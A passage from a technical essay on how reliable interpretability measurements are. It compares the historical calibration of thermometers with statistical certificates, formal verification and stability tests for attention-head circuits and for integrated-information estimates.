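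Averaging over models has a clearer theory when the aim is to learn which features matter in the data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging the importance scores of several models with averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model. One of the scores it studies, LOCO, is the increase in a model's prediction error without a given feature. Averaging the scores reduces their random variation but not the bias from each model's imperfect predictions. Averaging the predictions reduces that bias because the combined model predicts better.

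For LOCO with squared error, scoring the combined model multiplies the error of the averaged scores by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

apart from a term that shrinks as the sample grows. B is the number of models and ρ the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.2 leave 28% of the error, but ten with a correlation of 0.9 leave 91%. Experiments on simulated data confirmed the advantage for LOCO and for a measure based on Shapley values. There was little difference for measures that run one model on both original and altered data, because much of the model's error then cancels.

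Paillard and colleagues used both procedures on health data from 46,382 people to find blood proteins that help predict body mass index. Both identified well-known markers such as leptin. For some other proteins with a plausible biological role, the averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero, while the combined model gave clearer results. Those results don't help someone who has to explain one deployed model, because the combined model is a different model.

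*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) also reports a benefit from independent training. Explanations averaged over independently trained models had a stability of about 0.977, compared with 0.938 to 0.964 for methods whose models depended on each other. Stability measures repeatability, so it has the same limitation as a small spread.

### Regnault's thermometers

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature. A thermometer measures the volume of a liquid or the pressure of a gas, and converting that to a temperature requires a law relating the two. But testing the law requires already knowing the temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists dealt with this circularity, and NYU's notes on the book reproduce many of the measurements. Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water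 disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. Instruments of the same type should give the same reading in the same situation, even if their construction varies in ways that ought not to matter. Mercury thermometers failed when he varied the glass:

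| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This agreement showed that air was more consistent than mercury, and that a mercury thermometer was not a precise enough standard at high temperatures. As Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, it did not prove that the air thermometer showed the true temperature. Several types of thermometer could also have passed the test and still disagreed with each other. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by up to 2.95 degrees.

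Agreement between different types of instrument also mattered. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as about −40.5°C, using an electrical thermometer that he had compared with an air thermometer. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that result. At high temperatures, Josiah Wedgwood's scale, based on the shrinkage of clay, put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. Most rival methods gave roughly 1,700 to 2,200°F, and the modern value is about 1,763°F. According to NYU's notes on Chang's next chapter, each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's scale, and their main strength was their agreement. The rival methods relied on different physical processes, such as the expansion of metal and the melting of ice, so they were less likely to share an error than instruments of one design.

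William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, later defined temperature through thermodynamics, which allowed an independent check of Regnault's air thermometers. Experiments by Joule and Thomson showed that the thermometers agreed with the thermodynamic scale in practice, as the nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* recounts.

Regnault's reasoning assumed that a body has only one temperature in a given situation. A feature has no single importance until someone chooses a target, as the scores for x₁x₂ show. Once the target is fixed, a researcher can test an estimator by varying whatever the target's definition leaves open, such as the random seed, the number of samples or the number of steps along a path. If the results change substantially, the estimator has failed, as some SHAP estimators did when fresh background samples changed the top feature. Changing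 the baseline doesn't test the estimator in this way, because it changes the target.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly, and so do estimators that always return zero. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods estimate the same quantity in different ways. For example, a gradient estimate of a neuron's effect and an estimate fitted to patching results from other prompts can both be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong in the same way. Interpretability researchers can also check their estimates against exact effects by patching a few neurons, whereas Regnault had no exact temperatures to compare with.

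Agreement between substitutes for Φ in brain recordings is weaker evidence than agreement between Regnault's thermometers, because Φ has no defined value for a brain. If the substitutes agreed on a recording, this would be evidence that they respond to some common property of the signals, but not that the property is Φ.

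## Guarantees for a single claim

Many questions about a system don't require the exact value of a measure. A researcher may only need to know whether some set of at most three attention heads is sufficient for a task, or whether φ_s, the quantity that version 4.0 of integrated information theory uses to select a system, exceeds 0.5 bits. He et al. establish such claims with certificates, which are rules for when to stop an experiment and assert a claim. The probability of asserting a false claim is at most a chosen level α, usually 5%. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the researcher asserts nothing.

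### A certificate for one set of heads

To test the claim that a single set of heads has a success rate above 90%, the researcher patches all the heads on a random pair of prompts in each trial. The trial is a success if the model's output then favors the donor's answer. The evidence score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 95% success rate divided by its probability at a 90% rate. The researcher asserts the claim when the score reaches 20, which is 1/α. A run of 56 successes would be enough, but each failure cancels about 13 successes.

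If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. This limit covers the whole experiment, so the researcher can check the score after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result would produce false positives far more often than the test's stated error rate.

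If the true rate is 95%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

per trial. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 180 trials. In practice nobody knows the true rate in advance, so the certificate averages the scores for many possible rates, and this increases the number of trials.

### Information distance

The value 0.0167 is the information distance between a success rate of 95% and the nearest rate that would make the claim false, 90%. The general definition applies to any mechanism, meaning the rule by which a system's state produces its next state:

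D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θᵃ ‖ P_θ′ᵃ)

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would falsify the claim, and w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mechanisms' outcome distributions. The researcher divides the trials as informatively as possible, and the falsifying mechanism hardest to tell apart from the true one determines how much each trial reveals.

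He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. They also construct certificates that approach this minimum as α gets smaller. The table applies the formula to one set of heads, with a threshold of 90% and α = 5%.

| True success rate | Information distance | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
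| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Near the threshold, D* is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many trials. Certificates for circuits in GPT-2 models typically used 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of trials.

When D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. In one example, four noisy units that all influence each other have a φ_s of 0.28 bits, while a chain in which signals only travel forwards has a φ_s of 0. For every input, each possible output two steps later has the same probability in both systems. Someone who only sets the input and reads that output can therefore never certify that the first system is integrated. Also recording one interior unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

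### Jumps in φ_s and circuit size

Some measures select an item by one quantity and report another, so a small change can make the reported value jump. For example, φ_s is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. Suppose cut A severs three connections and loses 0.30 bits (0.100 per connection), while cut B severs ten and loses 1.01 bits (0.101 per connection). A has the smaller loss per connection, so φ_s is 0.30 bits. If a slight change in one unit lowers B's loss to 0.99 bits (0.099 per connection), B has the smaller loss per connection and φ_s jumps to 0.99 bits.

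To find out how common such jumps are, He and colleagues generated 400 random four-unit networks, 317 of which had at least one state with a positive φ_s. Starting from each of these states, they gradually changed the networks' weights and biases in random directions and found 849 jumps. In 99% of them, φ_s changed by at least a quarter of its larger value. A switch between cuts caused 720 of the jumps. The others occurred when the calculation selected a different past or future state, and all but one of these took φ_s to or from zero.

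Near a jump, a one-sided claim can be reliable even when an estimate is not. In one network with four equally reliable units, φ_s is 1.13 bits, but lowering one unit's reliability by 0.0001 reduces it to 0.33 bits. Estimates of φ_s from 65,536 observed transitions of the network with equal units were off by 0.80 bits on average. A certified lower bound from the same amount of data, which is correct on both sides of the jump, exceeded 0.31 bits in all 256 simulated datasets.

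Circuit size also jumps, because it is the size of the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues followed the best pair among 14 candidate heads through the last 200,000 training steps of a model with GPT-2's architecture. At five checkpoints, the pair's success rate was 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size was therefore 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

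### Wide margins and expensive claims

A claim can hold by a wide margin and still be hard to certify. In another four-unit network, φ_s jumps from 0.27 to 0.89 bits when the reliability of one unit rises past 75.79%. The claim that φ_s exceeds 0.5 bits is true by almost 0.4 bits just above this point but false just below it, so the researcher has to establish which side the reliability is on.

| Distance of the reliability from the jump (percentage points) | Margin of φ_s above 0.5 (bits) | Minimum average transitions | Median transitions used |
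|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | 0.43 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.53 | 0.40 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.13 | 0.39 | 800,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 12.9 million | 176 million |

From the first row to the last, the margin shrinks by about a tenth while the number of transitions grows more than 7,000-fold.

Claims that need a large budget to confirm are rare, but not exceptionally so. Among 6,000 random networks of this kind, φ_s exceeded 0.5 in 5,241, always by more than 0.12 bits. The budget needed at the 99th percentile of these claims was 880 times the median. For large budgets, the share of true claims that still cannot be confirmed falls no faster than the inverse square root of the budget per claim, so quadrupling that budget at best halves the share.

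The number of interventions needed to certify a circuit varies in the same way. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads for the names task succeed on 90.5% of prompt pairs, just above the 90% threshold, and certifying that three heads are enough took a median of 93,916 interventions. In one of the five other models with the same architecture, the best two heads succeed on 97.5% of prompt pairs, and certifying that two are enough took 391 interventions.

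### Many candidate sets

The claim that some set of at most three heads is sufficient covers 470 candidate sets even if the researcher considers only 14 heads. The researcher can give each set its own evidence score and average the scores. The average reaches at least 20 once one set's score reaches 20 × 470 = 9,400, whatever the other scores are. Since ln 9,400 is about 9.1 and ln 20 is about 3.0, that set needs roughly three times as many trials as it would if tested alone, in addition to the trials spent on other sets.

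Multiplying the scores is also valid but wasteful, because the researcher has to collect evidence about candidates that don't matter to the claim. In the GPT-2 models, this took 5 to 143 times as many interventions. A more conventional method, which sets a stricter threshold for each candidate when there are more candidates, did about as well as averaging.

Larger models have too many sets to list, so He and colleagues use a search to propose candidates. The first gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, and the weights never add up to more than 1. Each candidate's score includes only trials run after it was proposed, so the search can use gradients, or any other unreliable estimate, without weakening the guarantee. A poor search can only increase the computation needed for the certificate or prevent it from succeeding.

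### Equally accurate training runs

Pythia-160m has ten versions that differ only in their random training seed. He and colleagues measured how many heads in each version carry the answer to the names task, again with a threshold of 90%. Four of the versions show how much the results vary.

| Training run | Accuracy | Smallest sufficient set found | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
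| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 head | 99.4% |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 2 heads | 61.4% |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 3 heads | 27.7% |
| Original | 97.0% | 5 heads | 28.9% |

Of the ten runs, two needed one head, four needed two heads and three needed three heads. For the original run, no pair of heads is sufficient, but a set of three or four heads that the search missed might be.

The number also changes during training. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set found changed twelve times between successive checkpoints. A circuit found in one version of a model may therefore be out of date in the next, even if both perform the task equally well.

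### False claims from 100 prompts

Researchers often treat a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts, called a plug-in estimate, as its true success rate. If the true rate is 89.5%, the circuit will succeed on at least 91 of 100 prompts about 39% of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the rate exceeds 90%. Testing several candidate circuits makes this error more likely, because only one of them has to score above 90% by chance.

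In the GPT-2 models, plug-in estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%. The certificates produced no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits, which included sets half a point and two points below the threshold.

The results for Pythia were similar. For claims that were false by at most two percentage points, estimates from 100 prompts were wrong 38% of the time and estimates from 2,000 prompts were wrong 15% of the time. Over all 855 false claims, the error rates were 12% and 3.1%. The certificates were wrong in 163 of 171,000 audits, or about 0.1%.

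This comparison is partly unfair to estimates, because a careful researcher would report a margin of error and would not assert a claim that the margin leaves in doubt. For a single set and a fixed number of prompts, an ordinary confidence interval is enough. Certificates are most useful when the researcher is choosing among candidates or deciding when to stop as the data come in.

### 220 certificates in seven language models

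In the experiments so far, He and colleagues could compare the certificates with success rates calculated over a fixed collection of prompts. They then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. For each combination of model and task, they proceeded as follows:

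1. They searched for promising sets of heads on 256 pairs of prompts.
2. They estimated the success rates of the best sets on up to 4,000 further pairs.
3. They wrote down the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions.
4. They ran the certificates on newly drawn prompts.
5. They checked the certified sets on another 5,000 to 20,000 pairs.

Researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. In the final check, every certified set exceeded its threshold. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certificates, so researchers can estimate how many they will need before they start.

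He and colleagues wrote down a claim only if its estimated success rate was already more than 0.2 percentage points above the threshold, so the high rate of successful certification doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. The three failures all involved a threshold of 98% in the smallest model, where the most frequently tested sets succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time and the budget of 200,000 interventions ran out. Most of the computation came before the certificates. The searches and preliminary estimates took about 8 million interventions, although these reused stored activations, compared with 335,000 for the certificates.

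The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, so some of the 220 certificates could be wrong. The expected share of false claims among them is at most about 5%, according to a further calculation.

### "Some small set suffices" and "no smaller set does"

To certify that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, a researcher needs only one such set. The claim that no smaller set is sufficient requires evidence against every single head and every pair. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which has 576 heads, the costs for recalling capitals were very different:

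| Claim at a threshold of 90% | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads is sufficient | 100 |
| No single head is sufficient | 1,152 |
| No pair of heads is sufficient | 331,456 |

Most of the 165,600 pairs needed only two trials. If a pair's true success rate were at least 90%, it would fail both trials with a probability of at most 1%, so two failures are enough to rule it out. Testing so many pairs doesn't require a stricter threshold for each, because if some pair is sufficient, the researcher can assert the claim only after wrongly ruling out that pair, which has a probability of at most 5%.

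Together, the three certificates establish that the circuit size is exactly three, with a combined error probability of at most 15%. Ruling out the model's 31.7 million sets of three heads as well would take more than 63 million interventions, even with only two trials each.

He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this second kind that they tested, but they didn't test pairs in every model. The upper and lower limits on circuit size met in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For the largest model on the names task, the certificates show only that the size is between two and seven. Where the limits met, the size again varied between similarly accurate models. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

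### Proofs for whole regions of inputs

A certificate based on random prompts allows for occasional failures, and some of them could be very close to inputs on which the circuit works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule out such failures with neural network verification, software that proves a property for every input in a continuous region. They offer two guarantees:

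- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's for every input in small regions around chosen examples, with all other components fixed at constant values such as zero.
- Patching robustness: on the chosen examples themselves, the output stays within the tolerance for every set of values that the other components could take on inputs from a continuous region.

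To check input robustness, they connect the model and a copy of the circuit to the same input and use the verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. Their search starts with the whole model and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the tolerance.

They compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs, using small image models for four datasets. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling search met the tolerance throughout the regions, compared with 100% for the verified search, which accepts only circuits that do. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on the CIFAR-10 images. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

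Hadad and colleagues also prove lower limits on circuit size. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model breaks the required guarantee. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if {A, B} and {C, D} are blocking sets, a working circuit needs at least two components. They can therefore set a lower limit without testing every small circuit, and some of the circuits they found were as small as the limit allows.

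The condition that adding components never breaks a circuit doesn't always hold, as the earlier example of two cancelling nodes shows. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if a circuit has to satisfy both guarantees, if the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and if the components' possible values can occur in any combination. The main obstacle is that current verifiers can't scale to state-of-the-art models.

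### Stability when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that circuit searches can find different circuits when the example inputs change. Its method works with any search. In the standard version for images, the method deletes each example with 60% probability, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the runs show with 99.9% confidence that the search would include a component more than 95% of the time, the method certifies that component as part of the circuit. It certifies components as outside the circuit by the same standard and leaves the rest undecided.

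The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, because a single added example is absent from 60% of the runs and so can change the outcome in at most 40%. A component that the search included in more than 95% of runs would therefore still appear in more than 55%.

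The formula given by Anani and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that the decision about each certified component stays the same after such a change. Suppose the search always includes a component unless one particular new example is present, and adding that example lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%. The component keeps its majority but no longer reaches 95%, so the method would leave it undecided.

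The method doesn't certify that the circuit works, because a search that returned the same circuit for every dataset would pass. Anani and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately. For GPT-2 small on the names task, their circuit and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit were both 100% accurate on prompts like those used in the search, but theirs used 13% of the model's connections, while the EAP-IG circuit used 30%.

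For an image model with a separate circuit for each class, the circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. These figures are a poor measure of faithfulness. A circuit that performs much better than the model doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

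The three methods guarantee different things, so a circuit could pass one test and fail another.

| Method | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee applies | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than the threshold | Average over prompts from a stated source | Wrong with a probability of at most 5% |
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays close to the model's | Every input, or every replacement value, in a stated region | Mathematical proof |
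| Anani and colleagues | A component keeps its majority across repeated searches | Every dataset within r changes of the original | 99.9% confidence |

### Choices that a certificate doesn't test

Every certificate depends on choices the researcher made beforehand. For the names task, He and colleagues used twelve sentence templates and 149 first names, so their results don't automatically apply to other sentences. They replaced only the outputs of attention heads at the last token. Choosing different components, positions or thresholds could change the circuit size. For example, among the 14 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set has three heads at a 90% threshold and four at 95%.

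The intervention also determines what "sufficient" means. The three heads in GPT-2 small belong to a group that, according to earlier research, steers later heads away from the repeated name. Replacing their outputs changes the answer because the rest of the model is still running. This doesn't show that the three heads could perform the task alone, and their number can't be compared with the size of a circuit that has to work while everything else is held constant.

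The definition of success can also hide a problem, because a trial counts as a success if the model gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the original one, even when other tokens are more likely than both. By the same kind of comparison, SmolLM2-1.7B was 98.3% accurate on the multiple-choice task, but the right letter was its most likely next token on only 7% of prompts.

For φ_s, assumptions about the system can greatly reduce the number of transitions needed to certify a claim. In one four-unit network, a 95% chance of certifying that φ_s exceeds 1.004 bits required 7.5 million transitions when all 64 transition probabilities were unknown. The same method required about 260,000 when the researcher assumed that the wiring was known and that each unit was equally reliable in every state. The second certificate is valid only if those assumptions are true, and it doesn't test them.
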